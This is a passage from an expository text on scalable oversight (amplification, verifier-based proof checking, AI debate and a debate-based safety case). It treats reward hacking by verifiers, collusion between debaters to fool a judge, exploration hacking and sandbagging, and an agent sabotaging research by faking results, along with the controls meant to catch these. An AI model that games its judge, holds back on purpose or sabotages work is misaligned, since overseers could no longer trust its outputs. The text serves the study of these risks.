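Each summary was a separate training episode, and no reward passed from one level to another, so the setup resembles MONA. The researchers never distilled the process into a model that summarizes a book in one call.

In the final test, people read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average they were much worse than human-written summaries. Training on only the opening part of each book, with two levels of summaries, worked about as well as training on every level.

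Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level. During training, raters judged a higher-level summary only against the summaries it was based on, so they couldn't penalize errors already in those summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal.

### Amplified proof checking

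*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same pattern to mathematical proofs at a much larger scale. An answer key can't show whether a proof is sound, so the paper trained a *verifier*, an AI judge that lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier's reward was higher the closer its score came to a human expert's.

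With this reward, as in the training of the FARE judges, a verifier can earn full marks for the right score even if the errors it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the listed errors are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. This increase may overstate the improvement, because the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the same meta-verifier.

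The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs and assesses them itself. Of this reward, 76% was for the proof and 24% was for assessing it accurately. The rewards below assume that the explanations in the model's assessments are sound.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
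| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a failure therefore earns more than hiding it, although writing a good proof is worth much more than either.

Amplification helps the verifier keep up as the proof writer improves. The verifier runs many times on each new proof, and the meta-verifier votes on whether to uphold each analysis that reports a problem. If it upholds enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, that score becomes the proof's label. If it upholds none of the reported problems, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to human experts or are dropped from the dataset. The verifier then trains on these labels, so the combined judgment of many runs becomes the training signal for a single run. In the last two rounds, this procedure completely replaced human labeling, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' labels.

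To solve competition problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the criticism to revise the best, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The experts' grades show that the model didn't merely learn to fool its own verifier, but they don't show how much the automatic labels contributed, because the competition tests covered only the finished system.

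Repeated checking helps because most checks may miss a subtle error. If one check has a 10% chance of finding it, 64 independent checks have a 99.9% chance. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly accepts a proof only if all eight checks pass. Its verifier, trained with a meta-verifier's grades as the reward, substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 at judging proofs. But adding more checks doesn't help with errors that all of them tend to miss.

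In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) may have found such a blind spot. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs with a reward like DeepSeek's, but without the part for self-assessment. Their system entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 of 42 points, one above the cutoff for a gold medal. Its own verifiers and a separate jury of models both estimated about 32. The difference came entirely from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. Two points are little evidence, but both estimates were too high.

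Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, amplify the verifier by giving it a reference solution instead of extra calls. The solution makes mistakes much easier to locate. They then train a copy of the verifier to write the same criticism without the solution. They tested this on math problems that an 8-billion-parameter model solved less than a fifth of the time. After 20 rounds of criticism and revision, the model solved 27.4% of them with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems that the model had failed in all 32 initial attempts, the trained verifier roughly doubled its success rate.

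Adding a meta-verifier's grade to the verifier's reward had little effect in these experiments. That is only weak evidence against DeepSeek's method, because Wu and Raghunathan didn't have DeepSeek's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead.

The model that writes the solutions was also trained to use the verifier's criticism, but it was rewarded only when its final answer matched the key, so fooling the verifier brought no reward. Its success rate on first attempts, without any criticism, rose from 23.7% to 31.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. Most of this gain didn't depend on the special verifier, since a model that criticized its own work during training reached 29.8%. Both steps rely on known solutions or answers, so the method can't yet work on questions that nobody has solved.

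### Objections

Some tasks may not split into parts that people can handle separately. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues mention a novel in which affection builds through details too small to appear in any chapter summary. A harder case would be a general relativity textbook written by people who have never learned calculus and who each work for one day. No one person would understand the theory, so the understanding would have to come from how their notes fit together.

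Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, $X$ still has something to learn from, and the next round starts from a better model. They also point out that organizations often outperform individuals, even though their members have conflicting interests, which copies of a model wouldn't have. But a series of small gains can stop well short of the goal, and members of real organizations spend years learning things that nobody could explain to them in a day. Proof checking suits amplification unusually well because a single false step invalidates a proof, and a checker can examine each step by itself.

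Errors can also compound. If each answer is right only when both of its subanswers are right, and the simplest answers are right 99% of the time, accuracy falls to 53% after six levels. Asking each subquestion in three independent ways and taking the majority answer can reverse this, because it cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.03%. Combining two such answers gives an error rate of 0.06%, which is still below the original 1%, so errors shrink from level to level. This calculation assumes that the three answers have independent errors. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the three questions have to lead them to use different methods.

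Distillation may be the most dangerous step, because a model can match the amplified system on every training question and still behave differently elsewhere. A commenter on Christiano's post called making this step safe the hardest part of the approach. Another commenter suggested possible remedies, such as searching for inputs on which the model misbehaves, formally verifying its behavior and inspecting its internal workings. The first commenter doubted that a model restricted in these ways could compete with unrestricted ones and guessed, without data, that there was only a 30% chance that building a safe version would take at most ten times as long. Christiano had estimated a chance of perhaps as high as 50% that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless state-of-the-art agents.

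AlexMennen's answer is that the next round of amplification can correct errors introduced by distillation. This applies to errors that show up in the model's answers to subquestions. If the model misbehaves only in situations that the expert's questions never create, nobody will have a reason to correct it in the next round.

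## How does debate produce a training signal?

In amplification, someone has to choose which subquestions to ask. Debate gives this job to two competing models, and each has an incentive to direct the judge to the weakest part of the other's case. If they do this well, the judge only has to check those parts.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the debate game in *AI safety via debate*, a paper from OpenAI. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The verdict decides the reward, and the game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The debaters improve by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, so each faces a stronger opponent as training goes on.

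Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about beaches or temperatures, because strong debaters pursue only the points that could decide the debate. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was enough to defeat her original answer.

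The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an opponent can refute a false answer, and honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test, and note that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Debates can be short because a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, but judges may also struggle to apply this rule when the other points are convincing.

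Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. Some later versions assign the roles instead. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe one from Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Alice solves a math problem, Bob attacks the solution, and an AI judge decides whether Alice was right, which determines the reward. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first response. Bob may make false accusations, since his only purpose is to make Alice's training signal more accurate. Even in theory, the signal is accurate only if both models try as hard as they can to win, because two models that collude can fool the judge.

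Irving and colleagues suggest that, as in RLHF, a reward model could replace the human judge in most debates. A debater could then exploit the reward model's errors, but the opponent has a reason to expose the attempt.

### Why a short debate can settle a long question

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge asks how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 26, so at least one must be wrong. She says 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, where there are only 10. Her opponent, Bob, picks the upper half, and Alice has to divide it in the same way. After seven divisions she is claiming that a single number, such as 99, is prime. The judge only has to add a few numbers and notice that 99 is 9 times 11. For a range up to a trillion, 40 divisions would be enough.

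The same method works for any step-by-step computation without randomness. Alice states the result and the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half that contains an error. Twenty rounds narrow a million-step computation to a single step. Because the debaters have to write out the memory's contents each time, the computation must use a manageable amount of memory, but it can take an enormous number of steps.

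PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program $H$ whose running time is also polynomial. Longer debates let this judge settle harder problems.

| Statements before the verdict | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
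|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q)$ accepts the question by itself | P |
| One | $\exists x\; H(q, x)$: Alice can give evidence that $H$ accepts | NP |
| Two | $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y)$: Alice can give evidence that $H$ accepts whatever Bob replies | $\Sigma_2$P |
| A number that grows with the question | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$ | PSPACE |

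Ordinary reinforcement learning against a judge corresponds to the second row, because the judge has to recognize a good answer without help. In the last row, the correct verdict depends on every possible exchange of arguments, but perfect players need to show the judge only one exchange. Similarly, a weak Go player can tell which of two professionals won a game without understanding their moves.

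The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing that takes. In the prime-number example, Bob has to know which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues therefore present the result as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### The image experiment

Irving and colleagues also tested the game on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels of the handwriting. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one. Both saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones.

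| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels (%) | Honest wins, liar may change digits (%) | Honest wins, liar commits to a digit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Making the liar commit to a digit in advance helped a great deal, because the honest player then had only one false claim to refute. In most of the remaining errors, the liar passed another digit off as an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the handwriting, so the honest player couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have a line.

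The debaters were search procedures, not trained models. They ran 10,000 simulations per move with full access to the judge, and the researchers fixed in advance which one would be honest. The experiment therefore shows that honesty has an advantage in this game when both sides play well, but not that training would find the honest strategy. The baseline also used random pixels, so some of the gain may come from having a knowledgeable player choose the pixels rather than from debate between the players.

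### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to block these tactics. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous term and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the researchers added *cross-examination*, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at an earlier point, with no access to the rest of the debate. For AI debaters, this only requires running the model again without the later messages.

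Barnes and Christiano had no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which some step must be wrong but neither debater can find it. For example, the honest debater can use a standard test to show that the huge number RSA-2048 is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. To argue that it is prime, the dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without information about the factors that nobody has.

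A judge might reject the argument in this example, since factoring is hard and failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, a debater picks a plausible subclaim that would support the false answer and has about a 50% chance of being true, assumes it, and repeats the process. Each subclaim sounds like something an honest debater might say. After ten of them, about five will be false, which is usually enough to support a wrong conclusion.

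The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Suppose two arguments each have 1,000 steps and fail if any step is wrong. One is sound and the other has a single error. A judge who checks steps at random would need to check 900 for a 90% chance of finding the error. The opponent can only object to either argument by saying that it probably has a mistake somewhere. If the judge accepts such arguments, the liar can win, but if the judge rejects them, the honest debater loses.

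A debater can know that its opponent's conclusion is false without knowing where the argument fails. This problem is likely to arise when a model knows an answer from experience. An expert can be rightly confident of a conclusion without being able to prove it to a layperson in simple steps, and the expert's own reasoning may not reveal the flaw in an opposing argument with a different structure. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify only arguments that are small enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold despite a few. They expect iterated amplification to have the same limit.

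### Writing out the whole argument

One fix requires the debater to write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a debate as doubly efficient if the judge does little work and the honest debater does little more than solving the problem requires. Both conditions must hold even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

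In the simplest version, Alice writes out the complete argument, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has $T$ steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as $T \log T$, while the number of human judgments stays constant. A person could therefore supply the reward for an entire legal contract after reading a few sentences of it.

Obfuscation fails because a person can't check the step "there is no factor below $X$". Alice would have to write out an impossibly large number of divisions to make it checkable. If she does write out a complete argument, an honest Bob can find the error.

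Human judgments vary, so in another version Alice states probabilities. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, she might exclude a study and say there is a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw. This version assumes that small errors in these probabilities don't add up to a large error in the final answer's probability. If changing each of them by at most $\epsilon$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\epsilon$, the number of human judgments grows as $K^2$. The proof's formula requires millions of judgments per objection even when $K$ is 1, so the result describes how the number of judgments grows with the length of the argument, not how many a real debate would need.

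Doubly-efficient debate saves human effort, but it doesn't apply to many of the problems that the original game covers. The debaters must be able to produce an argument that people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. A model that has learned an answer from experience may be unable to produce such an argument. The debaters must also predict human judgments accurately.

### Betting on the subclaims

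*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the original game so that Bob estimates probabilities instead of looking for the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues from that subclaim until it reaches a claim that a person can judge. As in the original game, the debate expands only one branch of the argument.

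At each level, Alice receives

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a\,(z - \hat p),$$

and Bob receives the negative of this. Here $\hat p$ is Bob's earlier probability for the claim under debate, and $a$ is +1 if Alice says it is too low, −1 if she says it is too high and 0 if she accepts it. The number $z$ is 1 if the claim comes out true when the program draws answers to its subclaims from Bob's new probabilities, and 0 otherwise. Alice therefore gains if Bob contradicts himself in the direction she predicted. At the last level, $k = 0$, the human judgment replaces $z$. The constant $\rho$ is at least 1 and makes later levels count for more.

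Suppose Alice's claim is true only if ten subclaims are all true. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor her opponent Bob knows which. Bob can assign the claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 90%, which is consistent because he expects exactly one to be false. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. Her obfuscated argument therefore gains her nothing on average, even though Bob never found the flaw.

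Suppose all ten subclaims are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities. Alice gains 0.1 every time. But with 1,000 subclaims, he could give each one 99.9%, and Alice would gain only 0.001. Bob can therefore defeat a long chain of reasoning with errors that are almost too small to detect.

The protocol therefore needs arguments to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. A claim that needs ten subclaims to be true has $\rho = 10$, and one that needs 1,000 has $\rho = 1{,}000$. By contrast, suppose a claim about a drug rests on a majority of studies, and two thirds of them support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4 no matter how many studies there are.

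Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, where $d$ is the number of levels. Against any prover, some estimator with moderately more computing power can limit the average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where a smaller $\eta$ requires more computing. In principle, developers could tell from the average payoff whether training had produced correct answers.

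That payoff may be too small to measure. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, the honest prover is guaranteed only 1/4,096. $\eta$ must be even smaller than that for the limit on dishonest provers to be meaningful, and the proof's bound on the estimator's computation grows as $1/\eta^2$. The bound also grows as $8^q$ for $q$ subclaims per level, which is a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. These are upper bounds, so a trained estimator might need far less computation. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently.

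If a true answer has only unstable arguments, Alice loses. This is safer than accepting an obfuscated argument, but it doesn't meet Barnes and Christiano's challenge of telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. The protocol would reject less useful knowledge if models can often find independent lines of evidence for what they know, but the theorems don't address how often they can.

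### Can the debaters learn to play well?

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that most of this theory analyzes a game against a known judge, whereas debate is meant to be a training method. The debaters may be unable to find a winning strategy even if one exists. The researchers also doubt that advanced AI will surpass people mainly by solving problems that are hard in the worst case. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, seems to solve a very hard computational problem, but probably does so by learning which cases occur in nature.

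In one model of debate, the debaters face a series of questions. For each question, a "Proposer" gives an answer, the two sides exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. At the start, the debaters don't know exactly how the judge decides, and they never see the correct answers. The model measures success by how many answers the Proposer gets wrong.

The players' objectives affect whether debate rewards correct answers. Suppose there is one question with two answers, and the Proposer can support its answer with either of two arguments. One argument always leads the judge to the truth, and the other makes the judge repeat whatever the opponent says. If the opponent agrees with the Proposer, a wrong answer can keep winning indefinitely. An opponent trying to minimize its worst-case number of losses has no reason to avoid this, because in the worst case it loses every debate whatever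 it does. With these objectives, the Proposer can be wrong at least a quarter of the time on average while losing at most 1.5 debates in total.

Lechner and colleagues propose minimizing each side's *regret* instead, which for the opponent counts only losses it could have avoided. Agreeing with a wrong answer then counts against the opponent, and the expected number of wrong answers in the example falls to at most 1.5. They prove that the total number of wrong answers never exceeds the two debaters' combined regret.

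Even debaters that minimize their worst-case regret can get half the answers wrong in another constructed example, where winning depends on a detail that the Proposer has to guess afresh for each question. Two debaters that cooperate to find the truth get at most one wrong in the same example. Lechner and colleagues define a number called the *debate learning dimension* for a given set of possible judges. It equals the fewest mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without using randomness.

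One proposal is for developers to explore cooperative training, but the accompanying model of debate doesn't specify a reward that would produce cooperation. The debaters' shared goal is to reduce wrong answers, but nobody observes which answers are wrong during training. Rewarding both debaters for a favorable verdict would encourage them to fool the judge together.

The paper also finds that judge errors can do disproportionate harm. If the dimension is $d$ and the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts, then on some problems every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees correct answers except for $k$ errors, those errors add close to $k$ mistakes when $k$ is large. These are worst cases on artificial problems, and they don't show how sensitive a trained language model would be to judge errors. But they mean that a low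 error rate in the judge doesn't by itself guarantee a low error rate in the debaters.

### What a safety argument would need

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The idea comes from safety-critical engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for using safety cases mainly to justify finished systems, with too little attention to reducing hazards throughout a system's life.

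Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what such an argument would require if developers trained an AI research agent by debate. The danger they consider is that the agent sabotages its company's research, for example by producing false results. Their case needs four claims to be true:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
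2. With such play, the agent's answers are almost always correct.
3. The error rate stays low after the company starts using the agent.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with the errors that remain.

A good judge helps only with the second claim. The first can still fail because of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. If neither debater raises a strong objection, training never rewards it and a false answer can keep winning. The scores would level off just as they do when training succeeds.

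Developers would therefore need evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further to beat her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee of this. A weak judge can make the problem worse. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the correction of models that researchers had set up to underperform.

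The second claim holds only if the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments and the judge makes no serious systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, but Lechner and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. Some truths, such as which research direction is promising, may also be hard to defend step by step. A debater could also define a term differently in two subclaims without the judge noticing, because the judge sees only one branch. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

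To support the third claim, the company would keep running debates about the agent's actions and retraining it while it works, so that new kinds of tasks don't gradually raise the error rate. The fourth claim depends on limiting what the agent can do between updates. In the proposed setup, the agent works for about 12 hours in a datacenter with no outside connection and returns a research paper. The company then resets the datacenter, and the paper must pass several further debates before anyone uses it.

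Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent coordinates its remaining errors to do as much damage as possible. If the agent takes 1,000 actions between updates and 1% are wrong, the setup has to withstand about ten coordinated harmful actions. Where a single action could be catastrophic, a low average error rate isn't enough, and retraining afterward would come too late.

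## Under what conditions do reinforcement learning, amplification and debate teach the same behavior?

Reinforcement learning, approval, amplification and debate differ in who or what sets the model's target and how much that person or program examines before setting it. The table compares the simplest version of each. "Approval" means a method like MONA, and "amplification" means the version in which the model imitates the amplified answers.

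| | Ordinary RL | Approval | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a score or target | A whole episode | Each step separately | Each answer to a question | A whole exchange between two debaters |
| Who provides it | A fixed check or a learned evaluator | An overseer who forecasts how useful the step will be | A person helped by copies of the model | A judge who has heard both sides |
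| What the model learns | Actions that lead to a high return | Steps that the overseer rates highly | The answer the person would give with help | Answers and arguments that beat an equally strong opponent |
| What can correct an error | Later rewards correct the value function, but nothing inside training corrects the reward | The overseer's further thought, but not the results of the step | A later round, if a subquestion exposes the error | An opponent who finds the error and can explain it |
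| Where ideal training settles | The policy with the highest expected return | The policy that always takes the highest-rated step | HCH | An equilibrium, in which neither debater could win more often by changing strategy alone |

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares several of these end points. Amplification ends in HCH if it trains on imitation. If it trains on approval instead, it ends in a tree of people and models, where each model is trained to get the approval of a person who has an earlier model's help. Hubinger finds it much harder to guarantee that this tree would behave well than that HCH would. In debate, the first debater ends up defending whatever position is most likely to win, which may not be the true one, because a complicated claim can be hard to defend even if it is true.

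These differences don't matter on an easy question, such as the earlier question about the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026. Training against an answer key rewards 49, and an overseer who understands the halving trick approves the steps that lead to it. The amplified expert squares 07 and writes 49, and a debater who claims 43 loses as soon as the opponent points to the squaring. All four methods teach the model to answer 49 because whoever sets the target can tell that 49 is right. The methods can teach different answers when whoever sets the target can't tell which answer is right.

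The comparison on harder questions is mostly theoretical. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling among proposals that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Recent proof-checking systems combine many checks into a training label, which is one part of amplification, but they do not use the whole loop.

### Amplification with reinforcement learning

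Irving and colleagues devised debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they match the parts of the two methods. Amplification needs an Answerer, a Questioner who picks subquestions and a Checker who combines the replies. In debate, one debater acts as the Answerer, the opponent replaces the Questioner and the judge acts as the Checker. The main difference is that the Questioner imitates the subquestions people ask, while the opponent learns to raise whatever will defeat the Answerer. Beth Barnes, on the podcast AXRP (2021), describes the shared aim as an overseer who knows everything the model knows. In both methods, this knowledge would come from a tree of questions and answers that nobody writes out in full.

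Christiano argued in a 2018 online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues that reinforcement learning brings amplification very close to debate. In the version he described, the model writes two answers to a question, and a person asks it subquestions before picking the better answer. Training makes the model more likely to write answers that people pick. If the answers are Alaska and Bali, for example, the person might ask whether a passport would arrive in time for Bali. As in debate, a judge chooses between two rival answers by looking into a point that separates them.

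The two methods still reward the reply about the passport differently. In amplification, the model offers two replies and the person picks the better one with the help of further subquestions; the choice of destination plays no part. In debate, the reply comes from a debater who has already chosen a destination and earns a reward if that destination wins. The debater who chose Alaska therefore has a reason to say that the passport will be late, whether or not it will. Christiano and colleagues call this the largest conceptual difference between the two methods. Debate may teach the model to lie about the passport unless the opponent can always refute a false reply. In that case lying loses the debate, and both methods teach the same reply.

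Christiano considers the other differences incidental. For example, the person chooses the subquestions in amplification, but can also ask the model which subquestion to ask next. Irving and colleagues suggest training the Questioner to expose inconsistencies, which would make amplification more like debate, and training debaters on statements written by people, which would make debate more like amplification. They also describe a debate in which each turn has its own pair of debaters, scored only on their own statements. The seventh debater on one side then has no reason to defend a lie told by the second. However, the judge has to grade individual statements, which may be much harder than picking an overall winner.

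Even when the model is trained by imitation, amplification can teach the same behavior as reinforcement learning, because the expert can pick the best of several proposals for the model to imitate. Christiano notes that this copies reinforcement learning with roughly the same amount of compute and is just as dangerous, so he wants to find safer ways of splitting tasks.

Christiano also doubts that imitation alone can work for complicated outputs. Copying an expert exactly is usually harder than doing the expert's task, and an approximate copy can fail completely. For example, a robot arm might follow a person's movements closely but still close its fingers just beside the glass. He therefore expects amplification to combine imitation with reinforcement learning in the long run.

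Even with ideal training, amplification and debate may not be able to solve the same problems. The 2018 debate paper matched both to the complexity class PSPACE. A later post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, still lists basic debate under PSPACE but moves amplification up to EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. It lists debate with cross-examination under NEXP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Each class contains the one before it. These results assume models without realistic limits on their abilities, so they are little help in predicting which method would do better in practice.

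### Finding a buried error

Christiano thinks debate's main advantage is that it provides a way to choose which subquestions to train on. Suppose an answer depends on four subclaims, each of those depends on four more, and each of those on another four, and that one of the 64 claims at the bottom is false. Someone who picks a branch at random at each level has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the false claim, while a critic who knows where it is can reach it in three choices.

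A critic can do much better than chance without perfect knowledge. The last column below is for a critic that picks the right branch 80% of the time at each level.

| Levels | Claims at the bottom | Random path finds the error (%) | Fairly good critic finds it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 1.6 | 51 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.1 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001 | 11 |

In amplification, the expert can ask about all four subclaims instead of following a single path. But copies of the model answer each one in a single call, relying on what they learned in earlier rounds. If the false claim never came up in training, nothing has corrected the copies' error about it. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the training questions to cover every subquestion that might arise. The designer has to choose these questions and may leave out a claim that they don't suspect is false, while a debater who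 does suspect it can steer the debate toward it.

Debate also handles a large number of alternatives better than amplification does. Suppose a judge can compare any two vacation destinations. One debater names a destination and the other names a better one if it exists, so two statements can settle a choice among 1,000 destinations. An amplification tree that compares destinations in pairs needs ten levels to make the same choice. Irving and colleagues note that amplification loses this disadvantage if its Questioner also trains as an adversary.

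The same ability to pick a target can bias debate against answers that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Wei Dai, a commenter in the 2018 discussion, imagined an honest debater who gives a confidence level for each point. Even if the debater is well calibrated, about half of those levels will be somewhat too high. The opponent can study a few points closely and attack the one where the debater was most overconfident. An amplified expert would weigh all the points together instead of judging the answer by its weakest one.

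Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this. He suggested training a model to predict who would win a debate about each subclaim. This model would be a value function for arguments, since it would predict the verdict before the debate ends. With predictions for all four subclaims, a judge would no longer have to rely on the one under attack, and a critic could see which one was worth pursuing.

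Christiano and colleagues compare amplification's training loop to the Bellman update, which is used to learn value functions. Amplification moves the model's answer toward one built from its own answers to subquestions, but it uses no external reward.

### Moving between amplification and debate

Evan Hubinger proposed a way to combine the two methods in early 2020. In *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, each debater is an amplified system, meaning a person who can consult the model. A training round works as follows:

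1. A person with the model's help gives an argument, including an answer to the question.
2. A person with the model's help decides whether this is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, the other side gives the next argument, and the sides keep alternating.
3. When the exchange ends, a judge with the model's help decides which side's arguments were more useful.

The model is then trained both to imitate what the amplified systems wrote and to win the debate. An additional penalty discourages catastrophic behavior, which the judge looks for using tools that inspect the model's internal workings.

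If every exchange stops after one argument, there is no opponent to beat, so only imitation is left and the method is ordinary amplification. The longer the exchanges, the closer the method comes to debate. Developers can also shift the balance between the two by gradually reducing the weight of either imitation or winning. Hubinger hopes the method will use amplification wherever that gives good answers and debate where it doesn't.

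This depends on the person in the second step noticing a bad answer. A wrong but convincing first argument would end the exchange before an opponent could attack it. A commenter on the post also pointed out that the exchange might never end if a weak model could not give an argument that satisfied the judge.

Rohin Shah objected that the combination may lose the main theoretical reason for trusting debate. That reason applies to the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, which self-play is supposed to reach. In Hubinger's method, a person stands between the model and each argument, and people don't act as if they were playing a zero-sum game.

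Shah's example is a model that advises someone playing rock-paper-scissors. The person follows the advice, except that they play rock a third of the time when told to play paper. The unbeatable strategy is to play each move equally often. To get the person to do this, the model has to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%.

Imitation would pull the model away from this strategy. The person now plays paper 33% of the time, so a model that copies the person would recommend it equally often. The person would then play it only 22% of the time. After many rounds, paper would disappear, and the person would play rock two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. An opponent who always played paper would then win twice as often as they lost.

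Hubinger replied that the reward for winning is the same as in ordinary debate, and that he mainly wants training to end at amplification, so a slightly different equilibrium doesn't worry him much. He also expects the model and the amplified system to become almost identical by the end, so developers could still recover debate's equilibrium by shifting all the weight to winning. But in the rock-paper-scissors example, imitation makes the model and the person agree on a losing strategy. Putting all the weight on winning would restore balanced play, but only by making the model's advice differ from the person's moves again.

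The reply is more convincing if the person improves the model's arguments or at least passes them on faithfully. Shah himself suggested this defense, on the grounds that anyone trusted to run amplification should make the model's answers better. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger recommends giving more weight to imitation in most cases, because HCH is easier to understand than whatever wins a game. He also mentions training for reward while limiting how far the model may depart from HCH.

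### What agreement requires

Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical process that is far too large to run. It writes out every possible argument and counterargument, and a judge rules on every line of argument down to its smallest claims. Debate is meant to reach the same answer by following one line of argument, and amplification is meant to reach it through trained copies of the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning will also teach that answer if the reward favors it. For the methods to agree on a correct answer, people must judge the smallest claims reliably, training must converge fully, and the model must explore enough. There must also be an honest answer that the model can find and defend.

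#### Reliable judgment of the smallest claims

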